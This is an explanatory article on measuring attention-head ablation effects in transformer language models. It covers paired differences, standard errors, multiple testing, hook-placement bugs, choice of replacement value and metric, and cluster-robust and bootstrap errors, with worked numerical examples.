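# Do Most Attention Heads Have a Measurable Causal Effect? Separating Head Ablation Effects from Noise

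## What removing an attention head measures

In a head ablation experiment, a researcher disables one attention head in a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. The rest of the network runs as usual, and the researcher records how much worse (or better) the output becomes. Repeating this for every head is called a sweep, a common method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes. Sweeps are attractive because they intervene on the network. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) contrasts them with the older practice of plotting which words a head attends to and inferring its importance from the plot.

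In a sweep, a few heads typically have large effects and many have effects close to zero. A near-zero measurement could mean that the head does almost nothing on the inputs tested, or that the measurement is too coarse to show what it does. Still, a common interpretation, which goes back to Michel, Levy and Neubig's *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), is that most heads are dispensable.

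### Heads and the residual stream

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it holds a vector, a list of numbers that starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token.

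Attention layers move information from one position to another, and each contains several heads working in parallel. GPT-2 small, an old model of 124 million parameters that researchers still use as a test bed, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so 144 in all. A head does its work in three steps:

1. It multiplies the residual vector x_j at each position j by a matrix to get a value vector v_j.
2. For each position i it forms a weighted sum r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, where the attention weight A_ij fixes how much position i takes from position j.
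3. It multiplies r_i by an output matrix and adds the product to the residual stream at position i.

Standard code performs the last step for all the heads of a layer at once. It stacks their r vectors and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, the output projection W_O. As Elhage and colleagues show, the two descriptions are equivalent. Cut W_O into one block per head, and the product becomes a sum:

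W_O [r¹, r², …] = W_O¹ r¹ + W_O² r² + …

Each head therefore adds its own term to the stream, so "removing one head" has a definite meaning. Setting a head's r to zero before the projection deletes that head's term and leaves the layer's other terms unchanged. After the projection, the terms are mixed and no slice of the result belongs to a single head. Some researchers replace r with an average, or with its value on another input, rather than with zero. The definitions below apply to all of these methods.

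Each head adds its output to the stream separately, but the effects interact because every later layer computes its own output from the altered stream. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), the intact model had an accuracy of 0.843 on a probe task. Zeroing each of four first-layer heads on its own reduced accuracy to 0.831, 0.807, 0.772 and 0.596, drops that total 0.366. Zeroing all four together reduced it to 0.151, a drop of 0.692, while zeroing four other heads in the same layer did no damage (0.847). A single-head ablation thus measures what a head contributes while all the others are in place. If another head can do the same job, the ablated head will appear to have no effect. Michel and colleagues include this qualification in their conclusion that most heads are "redundant given the rest of the model".

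### From one input to an effect

Take some metric m, for instance the log-probability that the model gives to the correct next token. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For head h and input i, define

d(h,i) = m(i) − m(h,i),

where m(i) is the metric with the model intact and m(h,i) the metric with head h ablated. A positive value means that the head helped on that input. A difference of 0.03 nats means that ablation multiplied the probability of the correct token by e^(−0.03), or about 0.97.

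The effect of head h is the mean of d(h,i) over the n inputs in the study. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, measured it for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on a copying task, in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on one half of the examples. On the other half, their effects averaged 0.412 nats, enough to cut a probability by about a third. Random sets of five heads averaged 0.029 nats. Effect sizes are quite different in other settings. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) follows a 16-head model through training. At an early stage, every head had an effect below 0.02 nats, while late in training each first-layer head had an effect above 3 nats.

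Behind each such mean lies a scatter of single-input differences. Write s(h) for their standard deviation. If the inputs are independent, the standard error of the effect is

SE(h) = s(h) / √n,

which estimates how much the mean would vary from one sample of n inputs to another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this formula for comparing two language models on the same questions, and an intact model and the same model minus one head are just such a pair. Dividing the effect by its standard error gives the effect-to-standard-error ratio.

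Suppose a head has a mean difference of 0.03 nats over 100 inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its standard error is 0.2/√100 = 0.02, so the ratio of the mean to its standard error is 0.03/0.02 = 1.5. If a head has no true effect and the standard error is correct, this ratio roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so about 13% of such heads would have a ratio at least this far from zero in either direction.

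Subtracting input by input makes the estimate of a head's effect less noisy. The intact model's average log-probability in Huang's copying task was −0.83 nats over 200 examples, with a 95% interval from −0.90 to −0.76, which implies a standard error of about 0.036. Comparing two averages of that precision as though they came from separate samples would give a standard error of about 0.05 on the difference, too large to detect an effect of 0.03. Most of the spread in log-probability comes from some inputs being easier than others. An easy input usually stays easy when one head is removed, so the spread largely cancels in d(h,i).

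### Where the randomness comes from

Very little of the noise comes from the model. A chatbot's answers vary because the software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, but a researcher can avoid this variation by recording the probabilities themselves, as Miller recommends. The remaining noise is numerical. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from an AI company, explains that a language model's forward pass gives the same result every time for the same batch of requests. Small discrepancies appear when the batch size changes, because the hardware then adds numbers in a different order and rounds them differently. Huang reran every configuration of the study and reproduced the saved results byte for byte. This is reassuring about the code, but it doesn't show whether another sample of inputs would give the same effects.

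On a single input, d(h,i) is close to an exact quantity. It is almost never zero, because the term that ablation deletes is almost never a vector of zeros, so ablating almost any head changes almost any output a little. Uncertainty arises when we generalize from these inputs to others like them. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, make this point about edges, the connections between a network's components. An edge's effect can be computed exactly for one input, but it varies from input to input, and researchers want to know its mean over a distribution of inputs. In GPT-2 small, they found standard deviations that were often about half the mean.

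A spread of that size is harmless, because 100 independent inputs would give a ratio of 20. In the worked example above, however, the standard deviation is nearly seven times the mean. This can easily happen when a head helps on some inputs and hurts on others, because the effects partly cancel in the mean. Michel and colleagues encountered the same cancellation when they built a gradient-based importance score, and took absolute values to prevent it.

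Miller's framework treats the inputs as random draws from a larger, unseen population, and the standard error has meaning only relative to that population. In Huang's copying task, the population is every sequence the generating program could have built from its pool of common words, which is very different from English text in general. A researcher who cares only about 100 particular prompts needs no standard error for sampling, but then can't draw conclusions about other prompts.

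### Zero, detectable, large enough to matter

Saying that a head "has an effect" may answer any of three questions, and much confusion about most heads comes from failing to separate them.

A head's true mean effect on a continuous metric such as log-probability is almost certainly not exactly zero. We can infer this without an experiment, because the population mean would be exactly zero only if the head's output never affected the metric or if its benefits and harms cancelled exactly. Taken literally, the claim that "most heads have no effect" is therefore very probably false of any ordinary trained model. Testing against zero is still useful because an estimate many standard errors from zero shows whether the head helps or hurts on average.

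Whether a study can distinguish a head's effect from zero depends on the study as much as on the head. For a head with a true effect of 0.03 nats and a standard deviation of 0.2 across inputs, the expected ratio of the estimated effect to its standard error is 1.5 with 100 inputs, 3 with 400, and 15 with 10,000. A report that 20% of heads have a detectable effect means little without the number of inputs and the standard errors, since a larger sample would very likely have raised the percentage.

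How large an effect must be to matter is a judgement that depends on whether the researcher wants to shrink the model, explain a behaviour or find a target for intervention. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which uses ambiguous words to study how heads specialise, shows that an effect can be detectable but small. It measured R², the share of variance explained. In a model with 410 million parameters, averaged over layers, ablating the heads of interest reduced R² by 0.001 more than ablating baseline heads did. The standard error was 0.0002, so the difference was five standard errors from zero and clearly detectable. The paper still described the effect as very small, and it was absent in the best-performing layer. In a model with 14 million parameters, the same difference was 0.03, thirty times as large.

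A study may also be able to dismiss an effect as unimportant even when it cannot detect it. The head with effect 0.03 and standard error 0.02 has a 95% interval of 0.03 ± 1.96 × 0.02, or about −0.009 to 0.069 nats. If the researcher had decided beforehand that anything under 0.1 nats is unimportant, the data support calling this head unimportant, even though they do not show whether its effect is positive or negative. With a threshold of 0.05 nats, the interval includes values on both sides of the threshold, so the researcher would need more inputs to decide.

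### Hundreds of heads at once

Mixing up these questions leads to one mistake when studying a single head, but to many in a sweep. If 144 heads had no true effect, about seven would still show a ratio beyond ±1.96, the usual 5% cutoff. If the ratios were also independent, the largest would typically be about 2.8 in absolute value. Ranking the heads would still put some at the top, even though none had an effect.

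*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis involved many tests with no correction for their number, so some brain regions seemed to respond. The paper repeats the demonstration on a language model with random weights. The model has learned nothing about sentiment, but uncorrected tests still find components of its activations that correlate with the sentiment of film reviews.

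*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a more ordinary example. The researchers ran 119 tests to check whether doubling a sample from 50 to 100 pairs had changed any results. Five tests came out below p = 0.05, when about six would be expected by chance, and none survived a correction for multiple testing. The researchers hoped to find no differences and correctly attributed the five to chance. If a head ablation sweep of similar size reported five significant heads without saying how many were tested, readers would mistake the same kind of chance results for real effects.

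It is at least as easy to make the opposite error and conclude that a head has no effect because its measured effect is not statistically significant. Suppose 100 heads each have a true effect of 0.03 nats, and a researcher measures each one with a standard error of 0.02 nats. About 68 of them will miss the 5% significance cutoff because the sample is too small to detect an effect of that size reliably. Labeling those heads "no effect" would separate them from the other 32, even though all 100 have the same true effect.

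More inputs would reduce the standard errors, but halving them takes four times as many inputs. Exact measurement needs a separate intervention for every component on every prompt, so the compute required grows in proportion to both, as *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) notes. For small models, compute is a weak reason to use few inputs, since Huang's whole pipeline for GPT-2 small ran in 199 seconds on one processor without a graphics card. For a model with thousands of heads, compute is a real constraint, and some effects will stay too small for the study to distinguish from noise.

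All this suggests an order of work, in which each step uses the result of the one before:

1. Choose the ablation and the metric, which together define the effect.
2. Compute a standard error for every head, from differences taken input by input.
3. Establish the noise floor, the spread of effects or ratios to expect where there is no effect of the kind being claimed. A formula for the standard error can be wrong, and damage to a network can lower a metric for reasons unrelated to the claim.
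4. Count the heads that exceed the floor, allowing for how many heads the sweep tested.
5. Summarise last. Any ranking, correlation or percentage over all heads should come with the size of effect that the study could have missed.

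## Setting up the ablation and choosing the metric

A standard error can be correct even when the researcher has measured the wrong quantity. Huang found an example while auditing existing code for head ablation. The code appeared to disable one head of GPT-2 small at a time and returned a number for each of the 144 heads, but it actually deleted a mixture of all the heads in a layer.

### Before or after the output projection

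The error was placing a hook, a function that changes the numbers passing through part of a network, after the output projection instead of before it. In GPT-2 small, each head's vector r has 64 entries, so the stack of a layer's twelve heads has 768, as does the result of the projection. The first 64 entries of the stack come only from the first head, but the projection mixes the heads, so the first 64 entries of the result contain contributions from all twelve, and most of the first head's term is in the other 704. Zeroing a 64-entry slice of the result therefore removed a twelfth of the layer's entries but left most of the intended head's term in the stream.

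Huang ran the faulty and the correct version on the same 100 copying examples. Across the 144 heads, the correlation between the two sets of effects was only 0.057, and the five heads with the largest effects under one version did not overlap with the top five under the other. The two versions differed by an average of 0.067 nats per head, more than twice the average effect of a head in the held-out data. On DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the top five heads again did not overlap.

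More data would not have revealed the mistake. Deleting a slice of a layer's output also has a true mean effect, and the standard error of the estimate shrinks as 1/√n. With enough inputs, the researcher would get large effect-to-standard-error ratios and a stable ranking, even though none of the measurements was the effect of ablating a head.

The faulty code ran only because the stack and the layer's output happen to have the same length in GPT-2, which is not so in other models. Some models also break the assumption that a head's width equals the width of the residual stream divided by the number of heads, and a slice based on it can then cut across two heads. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) avoids this assumption, and *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) computes its slices from the actual width of the projection's input. In grouped-query attention,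 several heads share one set of value vectors, so zeroing a shared value vector disables every head in the group, while zeroing one head's r leaves the others intact.

### Floors and ceilings

Even with the hook in the right place, an ablation's effect is visible only if the metric can change. GPT-2 small got 199 of Huang's 200 copying examples right and none of 200 simple addition problems. Accuracy on addition is already zero, so it can't show damage from any ablation. Accuracy on copying can fall, but only when an ablation changes which token the model ranks first. Suppose the intact model gives the right word a probability of 0.60 and the runner-up 0.20. An ablation that cuts 0.60 to 0.45 lowers the right word's log probability by 0.29 nats, but accuracy doesn't change if that word still ranks first.

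Log-probability can measure damage on both tasks. Even on addition it averaged −7.44 nats, a typical probability of about 1 in 1,700 for the correct answer, so it could still fall. The choice of metric matters for any claim about most heads because, with 200 examples, accuracy changes in steps of half a percentage point. A sweep scored by accuracy will therefore tend to produce many heads with effects of exactly zero, and those zeros may come from the metric.

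Log-probability has a ceiling too. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.999, an ablation that lowers that token's raw score by one unit reduces its log-probability by only 0.0017 nats. Mean log-probability is also sensitive to rare large drops. If the probability falls from 0.5 to one in a million on a single input, the log-probability drops by 13 nats, which adds 0.13 nats to the mean drop over 100 inputs.

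Many researchers use the logit difference instead. A logit is the raw score that the model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one. In the 0.999 example, it would fall by the full unit. But the logit difference covers only two tokens. If an ablation lowers both scores equally and a third token becomes the most likely, the logit difference does not change.

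The choice of metric can change what appears important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared probability with logit difference in GPT-2 XL by intervening on the feed-forward layers, the main transformer component besides attention, while the model recalled facts. It used a ratio to measure how strongly the effects concentrated on the last token of the subject. The ratio was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. With another way of corrupting the prompt, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. Each comparison used the same model and interventions.

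### Huang's held-out test

After settling on the correct hook and log-probability, Huang asked how strong a conclusion the largest effects could support. Huang had split the copying examples into a discovery half and a held-out half before computing any head's effect. The top five of 144 noisy estimates rank highest partly by chance, and measuring the same five heads on new inputs removes that selection bias.

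The rank correlation between the two halves was 0.974 over all 144 heads, so the sample of sequences had little influence on the order of the heads. Four of the five chosen heads were in the first two layers.

For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and 90% of the sets had mean effects between −0.033 and 0.113 nats. Another 1,000 draws took heads from the same layers as the chosen ones, and 90% fell between 0.001 and 0.098 nats. No draw of either type reached the chosen heads' 0.412 nats. The p-value is (0 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.001, the smallest that 1,000 draws can give. The draws required no extra compute because they reused effects the sweep had already measured.

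The evidence that these heads serve copying in particular is much weaker. Huang ablated the same heads on the addition problems and subtracted that effect from the effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, which implies an effect of about 0.27 nats on addition, two-thirds of the effect on copying. For random sets of five heads, 90% of the differences lay between −0.130 and 0.163 (p = 0.078). Huang then ran a larger version with 500 examples per task, having committed in advance to report the result. The heads still had a larger effect than random heads (p = 0.001), but the difference between the tasks fell to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274. A true difference of 0.139 nats should have become clearer with more data. On DistilGPT2, however, the difference was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001), so the failure to find a clear difference between tasks on GPT-2 small does not hold for every model.

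This single-author preprint studies two small, closely related models, with one synthetic copying task. The finding about the hook depends least on those limits because it follows from the arithmetic of the output projection. The effect sizes also depend on the ablation method, since Huang always replaced the head's output with zero. Huang acknowledges that a head never outputs exactly zero in training, so some of the measured damage could come from the unfamiliar value.

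### Zero, an average, or another input

Ablating a head means replacing its output with another vector, since a head has no "off" setting. The common choices are a vector of zeros (zero ablation), the head's average output over a reference set of inputs (mean ablation), and its output on a different input (resample ablation).

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in models trained for mathematical reasoning, gives a useful way to compare the first two. Write a head's output on input x as

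a(x) = μ + δ(x),

where μ is the average over inputs and δ(x) is the part that varies with x. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation removes δ(x) and leaves μ in place. Mean ablation thus treats a head as absent when it no longer responds to the input, and zero ablation treats it as absent only when it writes nothing at all.

Zero ablation and mean ablation can rank different heads first. Suppose head A writes the same vector on every input, and later layers work properly only when that vector is present. Head B writes one vector when the answer is "John" and its exact opposite when the answer is "Mary", and the two answers are equally common. Setting A's output to zero raises the loss by 0.4 nats, and doing the same to B raises it by 0.2 nats, so zero ablation ranks A first. Under mean ablation, A's effect is exactly zero because its average output is the vector it always writes.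 B's average output is zero, so its effect is still 0.2 nats and it ranks first. Both rankings are valid. The model needs A's vector, but that vector doesn't depend on the text, so a constant term elsewhere in the network could supply it.

Researchers sometimes run only one of the two ablations and draw a conclusion that needs both. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) replaced the outputs of a small model's first-layer heads with their averages, and the mean squared error rose from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The paper concluded that the heads' outputs hardly depend on the input and that the heads are less useful. The result supports the first conclusion fairly well, although the error doubled. It doesn't show how useful the constant part of the outputs is, because mean ablation leaves that part in place.

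Zero ablation can also create an effect for a head that has nothing to do with the task. The later layers were trained only on residual streams that included this head's usual output. Without that output, a later head that does matter may receive a vector outside the range it was trained on and fail. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this explanation for why the reduced model needed more components to perform well with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

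Head B never writes its own average, however, so replacing its output with zero or with the mean gives later layers a vector they have not received from it before. Resample ablation avoids this problem for the single head because the replacement is an output that the head really produced, but that output may contradict the rest of the stream. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls this spoofing and distinguishes it from deletion, the loss of information that an ablation is meant to measure. The paper gives the example of a model that relies on one component alone to tell two inputs apart. If the researcher deletes that information, the model can do no better than assign each answer a probability of one half, which gives a loss of 0.69 nats. If the researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong answer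 and the loss is infinite.

The result of resampling also depends on which other input the researcher picks. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping outputs between them reveals components that track which leader is named. A component that represents only that the answer should be a country behaves the same on both prompts, so its measured effect is near zero. Picking the other input at random also adds noise, which the researcher can reduce by averaging over several inputs.

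Li and Janson measured how much these choices matter on a standard task in which GPT-2 small must supply a name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". They ablated all 144 heads and the twelve feed-forward blocks. Besides the three common ablations, they tried a matched input, which keeps the prompt's wording but changes the names. They also tried their own method, optimal ablation, which searches for the constant vector that damages the output least. They scored damage by how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones.

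| Replacement for the output | Mean effect | Rank correlation with matched-input ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Average over inputs | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Value on a random input | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Value on a matched input | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Best constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

Neither zero nor the best constant carries information about the input, so any damage from zero ablation beyond that of the best constant must come from spoofing. For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was 11% of the effect under zero ablation and 33% of that under mean ablation. Most of the effect measured with zero ablation on this task was therefore a reaction to the zeros. A head could easily have an effect many standard errors from zero under one replacement and no detectable effect under another in the same study.

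The choice between zero and mean ablation made little difference in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), which disabled the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of school mathematics problems. The score fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, and the spread over repeated samples was about six points. But these heads have very large effects, and the study otherwise used zero ablation, so this result is weak evidence of whether the two methods would agree on the small effects of most heads.

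*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) offers a likely reason for the varying results. It ablated individual units, the single entries of a model's vectors, in seven models. In five of them, the damage from zero ablation and the damage from mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. Those models had average activations very close to zero, so the two replacements were nearly the same vector. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2, the model on which researchers most often test their methods, where many averages lie far from zero.

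The effect of the replacement value also depends on how much of the model is replaced. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) first replaced the components it had identified as responsible for a prediction, and zeros, averages and resampled values gave results within seven points of one another. When it instead kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with averages and 3% with resampled values. A sweep removes one head at a time, so it resembles the first experiment, but most heads have such small effects that even modest differences between replacement values could matter.

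For a sweep that asks which heads respond usefully to the input, mean ablation is the better default, with averages computed separately for each token position. Zero ablation is better for measuring what happens when someone deletes a head to save compute. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation for two other reasons. Its prompts varied so much that a good reference average was hard to build, and in a pilot, mean ablation lowered the score from about 60 to about 50 whether the researchers ablated five "reasoning" heads or five comparison heads. The first reason is fair, but the second is weak because the two groups of heads may simply matter equally. The paper interprets its results only as evidence of what happens under complete removal.

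### Signed and unsigned metrics

A signed mean can hide many changes because helpful and harmful effects cancel out. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) ablated six important heads of a classifier together. The model then correctly identified 257 fewer positive cases but 50 more negative ones, a net loss of 207 correct answers, even though at least 307 answers had changed.

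Unsigned metrics prevent such cancellation. A researcher can average |d(h,i)|, or use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole set of next-token probabilities before and after ablation:

KL = Σ_t p(t) log( p(t) / q(t) ),

where p(t) is the probability that the intact model gives token t and q(t) the probability after ablation. KL is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. It needs no correct answer, which has a statistical benefit that Li and Janson point out: ordinary text supplies only one actual next word for each context, while KL uses the model's probabilities for all of them. It also counts heads that hold the model's confidence down. Removing such a head may improve the score on a task, but it still moves the output away from what the original model does.

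With an unsigned metric, zero no longer means "no effect on average". Take a head whose differences follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2 nats. Over 100 independent inputs, the mean signed difference has a standard error of 0.02, and the ratio of the mean to its standard error is usually between −2 and 2. The absolute differences have a mean of about 0.16 and a standard error of about 0.012, a ratio of 13. Both results are correct, because the head changes individual outputs but neither helps nor hurts on average. Almost every ablation changes almost every output a little, so if we tested the mean of an unsigned metric against zero, we would find nearly every head significant and learn nothing new from the count. An unsigned effect has to exceed some other reference level, such as the values that random heads produce or a size the researcher chose in advance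 as important.

Taking the absolute value after averaging causes a milder version of the same problem. A head with no true effect and a standard error of 0.02 nats has an average measured absolute effect of 0.016 nats, so a chart of absolute effects shows a positive bar for every head, even when there is only noise.

KL also widens the apparent gap between heads with large and small effects. For small changes, it grows with the square of the change in the logits, so a head that shifts them in the same direction by a tenth as much has about a hundredth of the KL. The same ablation sweep can therefore seem to show a few heads with large effects and the rest near zero under KL, but a much more gradual decline under a signed metric or the absolute difference.

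### Checks before the sweep

The most useful test of the code is to rebuild a quantity the model has already computed. In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) capture the attention weights A and the value vectors v, compute the weighted sums r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, and compare the result with the actual input to the output projection. They divide the size of the difference by the size of the original, and stop the run if this relative error exceeds 0.01. On Pythia-160M, a small research model, the error was 0.0002 with a correct layout. It was between 1.39 and 1.50 when they reversed the order of the heads, shifted the heads by some places or left out a transpose. Two unrelated arrays of equal size would give about √2, or 1.41, so these mistakes had scrambled the heads completely, although each left the array with a valid shape. The check adds negligible computation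 because it runs on one document, at the first, middle and last layers.

A successful rebuild shows that the researcher knows which numbers belong to which head. It does not test the intervention itself, for which a few more checks are worth running:

1. Ablate one head and confirm that only its slice of the projection's input changes. Then remove the hook and confirm that the original output returns exactly. Huang's code runs both tests before every sweep.
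2. Replace each head's output with its own value on the same input. Every effect should be zero apart from rounding.
3. Ablate all the heads, adding them in two different orders. The final outputs must agree, a check that *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* builds into its experiments.
4. Record the intact model's accuracy and average log-probability on the task. If either is close to a limit, change the task or the metric.
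5. For mean ablation, look at how many inputs stand behind each average. Li and Janson noticed that if only one prompt in the set reaches the last position, the "average" there is that prompt's own value, so they pooled the late positions. They also left the first token alone, since it was the same padding token in every prompt and carried no information to remove.
6. Repeat part of the sweep with a different replacement, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) did by rerunning its main zero-ablation experiments with averages.
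7. Save the metric for every head on every input, in a signed and an unsigned version. Averages alone are not enough to compute a standard error later.

The published description should also state the replacement, the metric and the reference set, because without them a reader cannot tell which effect the standard errors describe. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) observes that researchers often leave all three implicit.

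## Computing a standard error for each head's effect

A sweep that saves the metric for every head on every input produces a table with one row per input, one column per head and a difference d(h,i) in each cell. The mean of each column is that head's effect. The standard errors can be computed from the same table without running the model again, but the researcher first has to decide which rows count as independent observations. That decision can change the standard errors by a factor of two or more.

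### From differences to standard errors

The procedure has three steps:

1. Take paired differences. Both runs must use the same tokens and the same scored positions.
2. Choose the independent unit, which may be a single input or a whole cluster of inputs that share a source.
3. Compute the error from the variation between those units.

How much the pairing helps depends on how closely the two runs agree. Miller gives the standard error of a difference between two averages, A and B, as

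SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 r SE_A SE_B,

where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores across inputs. If both averages have the standard error from Huang's copying task, 0.036 nats, an r of 0.98 reduces the error of the difference from about 0.05 nats to 0.007. A head in the bulk barely changes most outputs, so r should be close to 1 for such heads. It also follows that a published table with one error bar for the intact model and another for the ablated model is not enough to work out the error of the effect, unless it also gives r.

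If the rows are independent, the paired formula from the first section, SE(h) = s(h)/√n, applies. It fails when rows come in groups. Tokens from one document share a topic, an author and a vocabulary, so a head that helps on one token is more likely to help on the next. Twenty tokens from one document therefore give less information about the head than twenty tokens from twenty documents.

The cluster-robust formula handles this by adding up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. Let d̄(h) be the effect of head h, and let the n rows fall into G clusters. For each cluster g, compute

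u_g(h) = Σ_{i in g} [d(h,i) − d̄(h)],

and then

SE_cl(h) = (1/n) √( G/(G−1) × Σ_g u_g(h)² ).

If the deviations within a document tend to have the same sign, their squared total is large, whereas unrelated deviations partly cancel. When every cluster has one row, the formula gives s(h)/√n again. Miller writes the same sum as products over all pairs of inputs in a cluster, without the factor G/(G−1), which is a small-sample correction. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), a guide for economists, gives a version for regression that reduces to the formula above when the only thing to estimate is a mean.

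The correction can be large in practice. Miller computed clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic models on three question sets. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the clustered error was 1.34 points and the naive one 0.44, a ratio of 3.05. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics question in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

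Miller's three ratios are for scores, but an ablation study needs the standard error of a difference. Pairing removes whatever makes a document easy or hard for both versions of the model, so differences may be less correlated within a document than scores are. They can still be correlated, because a head that copies repeated names will matter more in a document full of repeated names. It is safest to compute both SE(h) and SE_cl(h) for every head and compare them. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does paired and clustered comparisons of evaluation results, and according to its description, every routine in it is decades old.

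### Twenty tokens from each of 100 documents

In a hypothetical sweep that scores 20 tokens in each of 100 documents (2,000 in all), one head has an effect of 0.03 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.447 across tokens. The simple formula gives a standard error of 0.447/√2000 = 0.010. The effect is therefore 3.0 standard errors from zero, and the p-value is about 0.003, low enough that most readers would accept that the head has an effect.

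Now suppose that two tokens from the same document have a correlation of 0.2 in their differences. The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the mean. For clusters of equal size M with a correlation of ρ between members, it is

1 + (M − 1)ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8.

The standard error grows by a factor of √4.8, or about 2.2, to 0.022 nats. The ratio falls to about 1.4 and the p-value rises to about 0.17. The 2,000 tokens are equivalent to about 417 independent ones (2,000/4.8).

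This mistake does more harm in a sweep than in a study of one head. With standard errors 2.2 times too small, a head with no true effect has a ratio beyond ±1.96 about 37% of the time instead of 5%. In a model with 144 heads and no true effects, about 53 heads would appear significant instead of the expected seven, and a reader could easily conclude that a third of the heads have a measurable effect.

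A correlation of 0.2 is not extreme. MGSM has 2,500 questions in 250 groups of ten, and Miller's ratio of 1.88 implies a correlation of about 0.28 within a group, though this is again for scores. Much weaker correlations matter when clusters are large. With 1,000 tokens per document and ρ = 0.01, the design effect is 11 and the standard error more than triples.

The same arithmetic helps to plan a study. All rows below keep the head's effect at 0.03 nats, its standard deviation at 0.447 and the correlation at 0.2:

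| Documents | Tokens per document | Design effect | Standard error (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 4.8 | 0.022 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 200 | 40.8 | 0.020 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 10 | 2.8 | 0.017 | 1.8 |
| 400 | 20 | 4.8 | 0.011 | 2.7 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.010 | 3.0 |

Scoring ten times as many tokens in the same documents barely reduces the standard error, even though the extra tokens take almost no compute because one forward pass gives probabilities at every position. For the same number of scored tokens, using twice as many documents with half as many tokens each gives a smaller standard error. Miller also advises drawing whole clusters when cutting a large dataset down to estimate its variance, since a random subset of rows breaks up the groups and hides the correlation within them.

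Because real clusters differ in size and the correlation differs from head to head, a researcher shouldn't multiply every standard error by one factor taken from this formula. The cluster-robust formula doesn't require a value for ρ, and dividing SE_cl(h)² by SE(h)² gives each head's design effect.

### Resampling whole clusters

The cluster bootstrap estimates the same standard error by simulation. It builds many artificial datasets by drawing clusters from the real one with replacement, recomputes each head's effect in every dataset, and uses the spread of that effect across datasets as its standard error. A document drawn twice contributes all its tokens twice.

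```
# D[i, h] = intact metric minus metric with head h ablated, input i
# c[i]    = cluster of input i;  G = number of clusters

for each cluster g:
    S[g, :] = sum of the rows D[i, :] with c[i] == g   # one total per head
    N[g]    = number of those rows

effect = (sum of S over all g) / (sum of N over all g)

for b = 1 to 2000:
    draw = G cluster labels, chosen with replacement   # one draw for all heads
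    E[b, :] = (sum of S over draw) / (sum of N over draw)

SE[h] = sqrt(G / (G - 1)) * standard deviation of E[:, h]
```

The loop uses only the cluster totals, so it takes seconds even for a model with thousands of heads. With 2,000 draws, each standard error has a simulation error of roughly 1.6%. The factor in the last line is the same small-sample correction as before.

Miller recommends bootstrapping only for complicated estimators or sampling schemes, since a plain mean has a formula for its standard error. That is right for a single head's effect, and with enough clusters the two methods should agree closely, so each can be used to check the other's code. But sweeps are usually used to make claims about several heads at once, such as a ranking or the number of heads above some threshold. For those claims, it is important that the code uses the same draw for all heads in each bootstrap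 replicate.

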